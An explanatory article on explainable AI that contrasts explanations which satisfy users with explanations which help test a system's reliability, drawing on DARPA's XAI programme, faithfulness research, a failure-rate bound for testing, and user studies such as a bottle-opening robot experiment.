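# Explanations that satisfy users and explanations that help test whether an AI system is reliable

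## What it means for an explanation to satisfy a user or to help test a system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The need comes mainly from machine learning. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to tell a truck from a tree. Training adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's answers fit a set of examples, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why a given photograph got a given answer. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, some with government funding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Here, an explanation is any account of why a system gave an output or how it behaves in general. It can be a heat map over a photograph, an example from the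 training data, a few sentences of text or a small decision tree that imitates the larger system.

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use the example "Why is that car red?" In a physics lesson, the answer is about wavelengths of light. In a workshop that is repainting red cars blue, the answer is that nobody has painted this one yet. Both answers are true, but each is useless in the other setting. They add that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth, which leaves open how close it must be, and for whom. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a coarse, smoothed picture of the important regions may be enough for an ordinary user of an image classifier, while a developer who wants to repair the classifier may need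 all the available detail, including the evidence against its answer.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a detector that decides whether a photograph contains a vehicle. The company tests it on 1,000 photographs, 900 from forest and 100 from desert. The detector gets 882 of the forest photographs right (98%) and 60 of the desert photographs (60%), for an overall accuracy of 94.2%. A customer then uses it in a region where half the photographs come from forest and half from desert. Accuracy there is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%. The error rate has risen from 5.8% to 21%, even though the detector is the same.

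One explanation of the detector draws a neat outline around the vehicle in each photograph, and users rate it clear. Another marks the ground and trees behind the vehicle and shows that the score depends mainly on the background. Users may well find the second explanation odd, but it leads an engineer to test the detector on desert scenes.

Suppose the second explanation is correct. In the training photographs, vehicles usually stood on forest tracks, and the detector learned to respond to the tracks. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails under other conditions. Real classifiers have also relied on such correlations. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, a public image-recognition competition, that recognised boats by the water around them and horses by a copyright mark on many of the horse pictures. The organisers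 and entrants overlooked the mark for years.

### Satisfaction, plausibility and faithfulness

User satisfaction is how clear, complete and useful people say an explanation is. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and measures it with a questionnaire. Users rate how much they agree with statements about the explanation, for example that it has enough detail, seems complete, or lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to. A user can strongly agree with that last statement and be wrong, because the questionnaire doesn't test whether they can judge when to trust the tool.

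Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale on explanations of known quality. Eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were partly false, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details, so the result doesn't show whether people would give a lower rating to an explanation that is tidy, complete and false, like the outline around the vehicle.

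*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, how accurately it describes what produced the system's output. The outline is plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is also easy to achieve. In the experiments of *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

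Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people to judge explanations. If people already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation, so their judgement of it can only reflect how well it fits their expectations. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered, but in fact highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to reject outputs with highlighted punctuation and perform better, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

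These users seem to us to have all they need, as long as the punctuation keeps coinciding with errors. But an engineer who wants to know why the errors happen would learn nothing from the highlights and would waste a lot of time investigating the punctuation.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) draws a related distinction between descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader. Persuasion in this sense can be innocent, as when a researcher cuts an accurate but unreadable decision tree from forty levels to ten. Herman worries about using human ratings to choose explanation methods. People prefer explanations that match their expectations, such as the expectation that a vehicle detector looks at vehicles, and when those expectations are wrong,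 the ratings favor methods that repeat the mistake.

Measuring faithfulness requires intervening on the system. One common check is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. For the vehicle detector, an engineer could keep the vehicle and replace the forest behind it with sand. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, and they call for standards for deciding when a method is faithful enough for a given use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange heat map may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, and a person cannot tell which by looking at it. A reassuring heat map is ambiguous in the same way, with worse consequences if the model is faulty.

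### The user's question: is this output right?

A person with one photograph and one answer from the detector wants to know whether to accept the answer. An explanation might help by improving the person's mental model, their picture of how the system works. Researchers test a mental model by asking people to describe the system or to predict what it will do on new cases. Someone who has seen only the outlines would predict that the detector does as well in desert as in forest, while someone who has learned about the background would expect it to do worse in desert.

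Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, which in turn lead to well-placed trust and good performance. They caution that in earlier research on a simulated industrial process, operators could control the process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Each step in the hypothesis therefore needs to be measured separately.

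The last step in the chain is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It argues that trust ratings reveal neither. For example, a customer who trusts the vehicle detector completely and accepts every output will be right 79% of the time in the new region but will never catch an error.

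An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measures can differ. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw written explanations of the advice. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of participants who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

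Explanations improved participants' final decisions, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The system's advice was right 75% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their decisions. Participants averaged no more than 66.9% correct in any of the four versions of the experiment, so they would have done better by always following the system.

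### The tester's question: how often and where does the system fail?

An engineer who must decide whether to release the detector cares little about any single photograph and needs to know the detector's reliability, which is the probability that it performs as required, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses or length of time. A reliability figure is of little use without its conditions. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector gets ten photographs in a row right is 0.942¹⁰, or about 55%, with the test set's mix of scenes, but 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%, when half the scenes are in desert.

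People often confuse the user's question with the tester's, perhaps because the word "trust" covers both, but answering one does little to answer the other. A user who knows that the detector fails on 21% of photographs cannot tell from that figure whether it failed on this one, and a user who correctly accepts one output learns almost nothing about the failure rate.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what is needed in its real setting. NASA describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". Suppose the contract for the vehicle detector requires 94% accuracy on the 1,000 test photographs. The detector passes verification with 94.2%, but it fails validation if the customer needs 90% accuracy in the desert region where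 it is used. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use, and that testers may report results separately for different segments of the data. Separate results for desert photographs would have revealed the detector's low accuracy there.

### Estimating reliability with no explanation at all

Testers don't need to understand the detector to do any of this testing. They can count its failures, and they can draw a conclusion even if they find none.

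Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials, that is 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials would all pass less than one time in twenty. Stronger claims require many more trials. To bound the failure rate at one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure.

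Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a drug trial never recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such trials, warns against reading zero events as zero risk and recommends first checking how thorough the detection methods were. The same caution applies to testing AI systems, because the formula counts an unnoticed failure as a success. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If an improved vehicle detector passes 300 trials, 30 of them in desert, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% for the whole mix but about 10% for desert.

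The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. If all 300 photographs come from forest, the 1% bound applies to forest, and the test gives no bound for desert. The trials must also be independent, and 300 consecutive frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial. More trials of the same kind do not fix either problem. In the horse pictures of PASCAL VOC, the test photographs carried the same copyright marks as the training photographs, so a larger test from the same source would have made people more confident in the classifier without showing whether it relied on the marks.

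### What an explanation could add to testing

Counting failures gives the reliability figure, but an explanation can show the engineer *where to test next*. In the invented example, somebody had already labelled the photographs by scene, but the engineers could also have split the results by time of day, camera, weather, season or the colour of the vehicle. Twenty yes-or-no properties make 190 pairs, each with four combinations, so 1,000 photographs would be spread thinly over 760 groups. An explanation that points to the background narrows this search. Samek and Müller note that in an extreme case, such as the copyright mark, the explanation of one test image can be enough to reveal the misbehaviour.

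The heat map is still only a lead, however, because the engineer gets the figure of 60% from the desert trials. This makes an unfaithful explanation less dangerous in one respect, since an engineer who follows a false lead loses an afternoon before the trials correct it. A false reassurance may go uncorrected because it gives nobody a reason to run the trials.

An explanation could also help establish *why a failure occurred*. The desert failures might come from the missing forest tracks or from glare off the sand. The engineer can paste the same vehicles onto new backgrounds without changing the light. If accuracy drops sharply, the background is at least part of the cause. If accuracy holds, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the engineer investigates glare next.

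The cause then helps predict whether the failure will recur under new conditions, which the 3/n bound cannot do. A detector that depends on forest tracks should fail in car parks and in the desert at dusk, whereas one confused by glare should recover at dusk and fail again on snow. The 60% result is consistent with either cause. The right repair also depends on the cause, since adding desert photographs to the training set might raise the desert score but leave the detector just as dependent on backgrounds and liable to fail on another unfamiliar one.

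Recall and precision are the natural measures of whether explanations deliver these benefits. Recall is the share of real faults that a tester reports, and precision is the share of reported faults that are real. If the detector has four faults and a tester working from explanations reports five, of which two are real, recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/5, or 40%. A proper comparison would give other testers the same detector and the same hours without the explanations. Calculating recall also requires a full list of the faults, which nobody has for a system in ordinary use.

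## How DARPA's explainable AI programme measured explanations

DARPA published its call for research on explainable AI in August 2016, and the work ran from May 2017 to 2021. The agency considered both users and testers from the start. For example, soldiers who ride in a self-driving truck and test crews who decide which roads it may take might both want explanations of its behaviour.

### Users and testers in the 2016 call

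DARPA's 2016 call for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, targeted end users who depend on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore need to understand the reasons for them. One example was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-sifting algorithm and needs to know why it flagged a certain activity. Another was a test operator of a new autonomous system who needs to know why it acts as it does to decide how to use it in future missions.

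The test operator is an end user only in a loose sense. A soldier in the truck wants to know whether to let it take the next turn, whereas the test operator has to decide where it may drive for everyone who rides in it later. DARPA pointed out that operating conditions often differ from the design specification and that opportunities arise to use a system in unplanned missions; deciding whether the system suits those missions is part of validation.

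The analyst also had to do some of the tester's work. Algorithms of this kind produce false alarms, which the analyst must weed out, and they lose accuracy as new data come to differ from the data they learned from, a problem called model drift. Unlike a false alarm, which is one wrong output, drift is a change in the failure rate, so an analyst who looks only at single outputs can miss it for a long time.

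Testers had become somewhat less prominent by 2019. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha's account of the first years of the work, the test operator of the original example had become an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. (Gunning managed the programme, and Aha worked at its evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory.) However, the teams at Oregon State University and the Palo Alto Research Center were still designing tools for test pilots.

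DARPA listed its measures of a good explanation roughly in order of difficulty. The most basic explanation would account for a single decision, and a more advanced one would show the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model. The most advanced would let the user identify and correct the system's mistakes. DARPA doubted that the teams would achieve this, because correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

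That doubt is reasonable about correcting errors but much less so about identifying them. An engineer can discover that a vehicle detector fails in the desert without knowing how to repair it. The call treated identifying and correcting errors as one capability, and so gave both the lowest priority.

The planned evaluations followed the same priorities. The evaluator would give a team a problem, with training data or a simulator, and the team would train an explainable model and add an interface to it. People would then do tasks while the system explained its decisions. The evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped, and would test existing machine learning methods with a plain interface for comparison. None of these steps involved giving people a system with a known defect and asking them to find it.

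### What counted as an effective explanation

Gunning and Aha considered an explanation effective if it helps people. They acknowledged that an automatic measure would be convenient, but held that only experiments with users could show how well a system explains itself. Their evaluation framework dates back to the programme's call for proposals and has five headings: satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust and correctability, which they labelled "Extra Credit". Their article also has a table of measurement categories for the teams' own experiments, which differ from these five headings.

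| Heading | In the framework | In the measurement table |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | No heading | Accuracy, compared with the best systems that don't explain |
| Explanation goodness | No heading | Features of the explanation, judged against set criteria |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity and utility | Ratings of completeness, usefulness, accuracy and satisfaction |
| Mental model | Understanding of single decisions and of the whole model; assessment of strengths and weaknesses; predictions of what the system will do and how to intervene | Understanding of the system; predictions of its behaviour in new situations |
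| Task performance | Better decisions by the user; artificial tasks that test understanding | Success at the tasks the system supports |
| Trust | Appropriate future use and trust | Knowing when to trust the system's outputs and when not to |
| Correctability | Identifying errors, correcting errors, continuous training ("Extra Credit") | No heading |

The measurement table gained a row for the model's accuracy, which matters a great deal to a tester, but lost the row for errors. At least one team, at the University of Texas at Dallas, was still building an interface through which users could debug a model. But the teams had no shared measure of success at finding faults, such as recall or precision, and the table would not have shown whether a team had tried to find them.

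In the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), the programme's psychologists described detecting bugs and odd cases as promising tasks for evaluation, because people who do them have to explore the system and explain it to themselves. They also wanted evaluators to measure how well the person and the machine performed together and separately.

Extra credit aside, the assessment of strengths and weaknesses comes closest to the tester's question. Evaluators could ask users of the invented vehicle detector where it does well and where it fails, then score the answers against its actual results. A user who says it fails in the desert has learned something an engineer can use. But the score depends on where the detector was tested. If the evaluators had tested it only in forest, a user who wrongly believed it works everywhere would get full marks.

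Appropriate trust is relevant to reliability for the same reason, and measuring it has the same limit. Researchers can tell justified reliance from blind reliance only in cases where they know the right answer.

Neither list includes a test of faithfulness. Users could rate an explanation's accuracy, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring faithfulness by human judgement applies to those ratings. A team could therefore do well under every heading with explanations that misdescribed the model, provided they were clear and happened to help.

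### Four versions of each experiment

Gunning and Aha set out four experimental conditions. One group uses the explainable system but sees no explanations. Another group sees an explanation for every recommendation, decision and action. A third group sees explanations with some element removed, so that the researchers can find out which elements matter. The control group uses a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations.

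DARPA included a control group because it assumed that making a model explainable may reduce its accuracy. A decision tree, for example, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a deep neural network. Suppose that a control group using the best unexplainable vehicle detector makes the right decision 82% of the time. People using the explainable detector are right 78% of the time if the explanations are hidden and 84% if they are visible. Showing the explanations adds six percentage points, but switching to the explainable model loses four, so a customer gains only two. Without the control group, a team would have reported a gain of six points because it could not have measured the loss from switching models.

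This is a good design for finding out whether explanations help users, but it also needs to split the results by whether the system was right. Without that split, the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues would have looked like a plain success.

All four conditions vary what people see but not the system's faults, which limits their use to a tester. An experiment on fault-finding would vary the faults too. Some testers would get a sound vehicle detector and others a detector with a planted fault, and only some people in each group would get explanations. The researchers could then learn whether explanations help people find the fault, and whether they also lead people to report faults in the sound detector.

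### The satisfaction scale

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and two partner organisations. Hoffman and colleagues published its satisfaction scale in 2018. Users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so totals run from 8 to 40. Some statements cover detail, completeness and trust. Others cover whether the explanation "tells me how to use" the tool, is "useful to my goals" and shows users how accurate the tool is.

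The statement about accuracy measures only users' impression of the system's reliability. Researchers could check that impression by asking users to estimate the system's accuracy. Suppose people who use the vehicle detector in the half-desert region strongly agree that the explanation shows how accurate the detector is, then estimate its accuracy at 95%. The true figure is 79%, so the explanation has satisfied them but misled them.

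To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Fifteen of the 35 called themselves computer scientists and three called themselves psychologists. Hoffman's team converted the share of "essential" and "useful" answers into a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half the raters gave one of those answers. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists (a share of 80%) and 0.43 among people with doctorates (about 72%). The team cited a threshold of 0.50 but considered 0.43 reasonably high agreement for a sample of this size. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many raters found confusing.

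The scale had good internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that people who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too. This indicates that the statements measure the same thing, and the panel's judgements suggest that they measure satisfaction. Neither result shows that satisfied people understand the system.

In the trial with eight volunteers, the good explanations received an average score of 42.75, but eight statements with a maximum rating of 5 can total at most 40. The volunteers may have rated all nine draft statements, which would allow a total of 45. If so, the trial did not test the finished scale.

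*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the later journal version, has seven statements in the scale and omits the one about when to trust the tool and when not to. It also warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

The psychologists also wrote a checklist of explanation goodness. Its seven yes-or-no items are very similar to the statements in the satisfaction scale, but independent researchers answer them, judging the explanation on its own, outside any task. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system. An explanation can pass the checklist and still not help users do their work. *Position* (2020), a workshop paper, makes a practical case for goodness methods: user ratings are adequate for one explanation or a few, but larger-scale evaluation needs a method that doesn't depend on them.

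The *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in the programme's public toolkit, XAITK, includes accuracy about the thing explained among the marks of a good explanation, but none of the checklist's items covers it. Judges say whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed and complete enough, and whether it lets them know how accurate and trustworthy *the tool* is. The neat outline around the vehicle might well pass even if it were inaccurate.

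Hoffman and colleagues recommended that evaluators go beyond ratings and test people's mental models using more than one method, though a representative group of 10 to 12 participants could be enough. One method is to have people predict what the system will do, say how confident they are and give their reasons. Another is a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for things that are wrong in an explanation. This resembles testing a system for faults, but a tester has to find faults in the system itself, and the explanation may or may not point to them.

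They also suggested that the most direct test of a system may be how readily prospective users adopt it, while admitting that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade many of them. Vendors can reasonably measure adoption, but customers who have seen the vehicle detector only in forest would gladly adopt it, and that would not show whether it works in the desert.

### From common problems to graded studies

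DARPA selected eleven teams to build explainable systems, in addition to the psychology team. The eleven teams' subjects varied widely. For example, Berkeley worked on driving and the strategy game StarCraft II, Charles River Analytics on pedestrian detection and Atari games, and Texas A&M on social media posts and news sites.

DARPA had planned for the teams to choose their own test problems for the first 18 months and then spend 30 months on common problems that the evaluator would define. Gunning and Aha described the second phase more loosely, saying that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. The programme eventually dropped the common problems because its organisers thought they would learn more from a range of approaches in many domains.

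There is a good case for not setting the eleven teams a common problem. It would have compared a team that explains a drone's flight path with one that explains answers to questions about pictures, and teams tend to tune their systems to a fixed test. But without a common problem, nobody can rank the teams. If one team's explanations averaged 34 out of 40 for satisfaction and another's 29, the gap could come from better explanations, an easier task, more patient participants or a more accurate underlying model. Gains in task performance can't be compared across teams for the same reason.

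Hoffman and colleagues had proposed counting the practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard of performance, which might allow a fair comparison between different systems. Somebody would still have to set the standards, and it is hard to see how to make one for StarCraft and one for news stories equally demanding.

The programme also gave up on a computational model of explanation. DARPA had wanted the psychology team to write software that predicted how well an explanation would work, and to check the predictions each year against the other teams' results. The team instead produced descriptive models of how explanations lead to understanding, performance and trust. Predictive software could have let developers discard weak explanations before recruiting participants, but without it they depended on user studies.

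The programme's experiments had 12,700 participants in total, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants were therefore probably not intelligence analysts or test pilots.

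These are large numbers of participants for research on people, but they do not show how often the AI systems fail. If 1,000 people look at the same 20 outputs, the researchers have still tested the system only 20 times. Even if all 20 outputs were right, the system's true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 14%.

In the programme's final year, Eric Vorm's team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an explanation scoring system that, despite its name, graded the design of user studies. The evaluators scored each study's task, domain, explanations, interface, choice of users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A sound experiment could presumably score highly even if it showed that the team's explanations helped nobody, which is appropriate for a system that grades study design.

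The scores make the programme's results more believable, whatever a given study measured. They cannot turn a study of satisfaction into a study of reliability. (A scorecard with a similar name did something else. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, offered a way to appraise how far an AI system helps users explain it to themselves.)

### What the programme concluded

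Turek's first listed takeaway is that users prefer AI systems that give explanations with their decisions over systems that give only decisions. This is easy to believe but has no bearing on reliability, since people would presumably also prefer the vehicle detector with the neat outline.

A more important takeaway for testers is that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual inputs at the margins of what a system can handle. Turek gives no figures for this. It may be partly because users have more room to improve at catching errors. If they already accept 95% of the system's correct answers, explanations can add at most five points, but if they catch only 20% of its errors, explanations can add up to 80. The used-car experiment found no such benefit. Both results can be true, because the tasks and explanations differed, but then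 the takeaway applies to some of the programme's studies and not to explanations in general.

Where it does hold, it describes the person and the system together. Suppose that explanations let users catch a third of the vehicle detector's errors in the half-desert region, but also lead them to overrule 5% of its correct answers. The joint error rate falls from 21% to about 18% (two thirds of 21%, plus 5% of 79%). This benefits the customer, but the detector itself still fails on 21% of photographs, and a customer who later runs it without a person watching will get all of those failures. An engineer benefits only if somebody collects the outputs that users rejected and looks for a pattern that could point to the cause, such as most of them being desert photographs.

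Two further takeaways are that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them, and that the work of interpreting an explanation can make performance worse. These limits matter less to a tester, because an engineer deciding whether to release a thousand trucks can spend an hour studying an explanation that a soldier in a moving truck would have no time to study.

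Turek adds that measures can change over time. Hoffman and colleagues had expected trust to change, and advised the teams to measure it repeatedly during an experiment. They described a user who comes to trust a system for good reasons, sees it make a mistake that no human would make, and then doubts everything it does. A single rating at the end of a session would depend heavily on whether the system had just made such a mistake.

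Berkeley's work on systems that take advice produced the takeaway that goes furthest beyond explanation. Its self-driving system changes its behaviour to follow written rules from a user. According to Turek, such advice improved the car's safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Advice can supply knowledge of the world that the training missed, so it comes close to correcting mistakes, which DARPA thought in 2016 that most techniques could not do.

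Some of this trust may be well founded. A passenger who tells the car to slow down near schools, and then watches it do so, has evidence that it follows that rule. But advice also changes the system that the engineers tested. If they had run 300 trials without a failure to bound the car's failure rate at 1%, that bound would apply to the car as it was before the advice, and they would have to run new trials to find out whether the rule had side effects.

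Berkeley's "guided zoom" technique uses methods from explanation research to check an image classifier's predictions without involving a user. It compares the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct a wrong prediction. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These accuracy measurements are direct evidence about reliability, at least for pictures like those in the three sets.

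By the end of the programme, testers were again treated as a separate group. Turek distinguishes AI experts who debug a system, subject experts who test and evaluate it, end users, and regulators, and his timeline of a system's development includes verification and validation as well as acceptance testing. Some projects served these people directly. Carnegie Mellon built a tool for examining classifiers that an attacker had poisoned, and Rutgers and GE Healthcare meant their explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses for developers as well as radiologists. Each team chose its own task and measure of success, so readers have to go through the studies one at a time to learn what the explanations did for reliability.

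## A bottle-opening robot: trust ratings against task performance

A UCLA-led team, one of the eleven in DARPA's programme, taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports how well the robot did this and, from a separate experiment, how much people trusted it after seeing different explanations of its behaviour. Comparing the two sets of results can help show whether the parts of the system that earned trust also helped the robot open the bottles.

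### Two models for one task

Safety caps are hard to learn from video because a camera shows a hand twisting the cap but not how hard it pushes down. The demonstrators therefore wore a glove with 26 force sensors. They opened bottles 64 times: 29 with a plain cap, 23 with a cap that has to be pushed and twisted, and 12 with a cap that opens only if pinched at certain points. The researchers used these recordings to build two models.

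The symbolic planner learns the order of the actions. It treats each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions such as "grasp", "push", "twist" and "pull", and derives a probabilistic grammar from these sentences. The grammar gives the probability of each possible next action based on what the robot has done so far. The planner doesn't use touch data from the gripper, so it cannot detect whether the last push released the lock.

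The haptic model, a neural network, chooses the next action from touch and force. The robot's gripper is very different from a hand and produced only four numbers at each moment (its position and the force in three directions), while the glove produced 80. The network compresses the 80 numbers to eight and learns to translate the gripper's four readings into the same eight. It then predicts the next action a human demonstrator would have taken, but doesn't plan beyond that step.

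A parser combines the two by searching the action sequences that the grammar allows and weighting them by the haptic model's predictions. Suppose the robot has just grasped a cap, and the grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4. If the haptic model gives pushing 0.2 and pinching 0.7, the products are 0.12 and 0.28, so the robot pinches. The real algorithm does this for the whole sequence. An action that the grammar does not allow scores zero, whatever probability the haptic model gives it.

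Edmonds and colleagues tested the planner alone, the haptic model alone and the combination on the three familiar bottles and two new ones, with 31 tries per bottle. The combination did best on every bottle, and its overall advantage over both the planner (P = 0.0015) and the haptic model (P < 0.001) was significant. The two single models did about equally well overall (P = 0.72), though the planner was slightly better on the plain cap and the haptic model was better on the pinch cap. The haptic model did much worse on the new bottles, while the planner largely maintained its performance.

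This is good evidence that each model contributed something. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because 31 tries is a small sample. Even if the robot had opened one of the bottles in all 31 tries, its failure rate on that bottle could still be as high as 9%.

### What the panels did to trust

For the trust experiment, the researchers recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who did not understand the display of forces. The remaining 150 formed five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One group saw the planner's choice of actions in real time, another saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased, and a third saw both. A fourth group read a short text at the end of each video, written by the researchers,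 about why the robot had succeeded or failed. The control group saw no explanation.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. Next they watched a new attempt without any panels and predicted the robot's next action at each step, choosing from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) lists the averages:

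| Explanation | Trust rating (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Force panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Plan panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The plan panel, alone or with the force panel, raised trust significantly above the control group's. The force panel alone did not, and neither did the text summary, although people who read the summary predicted what the robot would do better than the control group did.

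Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust a machine more if they can predict it. This seems wrong to us, because someone could perfectly predict a robot that drops every bottle and still have good reason not to trust it with one. The predictions are better understood as a test of people's mental model of the robot, and the plan panel did well on that test.

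The paper's main conclusion is that the explanations that best foster trust need not come from the components that contribute most to performance. The haptic model mattered a great deal on the hardest cap, yet the force panel that explained it did little for trust. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the plan panel's 6.2-point lead in trust over the force panel was not significant, and neither was the difference in overall success between the haptic model and the planner. A better argument is that adding the haptic model to the planner made the robot significantly more successful, while adding the force panel to the plan panel raised trust by only 0.7 points. An engineer who used trust ratings to decide which components to keep might have removed the haptic model, and the robot would have opened fewer bottles.

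We can't tell from these results whether people trusted the robot the right amount. All five groups saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the 11-point gap between the group with both panels and the group with none cannot reflect a difference in the robot's performance. The panels may have made people overconfident if the robot opens that bottle 70% of the time, or corrected undue doubt if it opens it 90% of the time. The researchers could have asked participants how many times in 31 tries they expected the robot to succeed, and compared the answers with the real count. They also used only a successful attempt for the prediction task, so they did not test whether participants could foresee a failure.

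The force panel might still have been useful to an engineer, though the experiment did not test this. In the failed attempt, for example, the panel could have shown that the gripper never pressed hard enough.

Ratings taken after two videos may not last either. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation's effect faded as people watched more trials, and that people's behaviour showed changes in trust that did not appear in their survey answers. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot.

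In an account of the bottle study for general readers, Edmonds and Zhu describe the next challenge as moving from trusting a robot to do one task to trusting it in general. A tester should probably not make that leap, because a reliability figure for opening push-and-twist caps doesn't measure how reliably the robot pours out the right number of pills.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

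Participants in the bottle study did not make decisions with the robot's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants did make decisions with help from a simulated AI. They looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether the fat content of each plate exceeded a given percentage. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the photographs. For half of the photographs, the explanation was four plates that the AI classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

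The study had 102 participants after exclusions. The 18 who worked without the AI got 46% right, the 19 who saw only its advice got 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations got 74%. In this last group, 65% said they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists than when it showed similar plates, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they did worse with the ingredient lists, answering correctly 48% of the time, compared with 63% with the similar plates. When the AI was right, the scores were 81% and 78%, too close to tell apart.

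The similar plates probably helped because people could see the mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of fries revealed the error.

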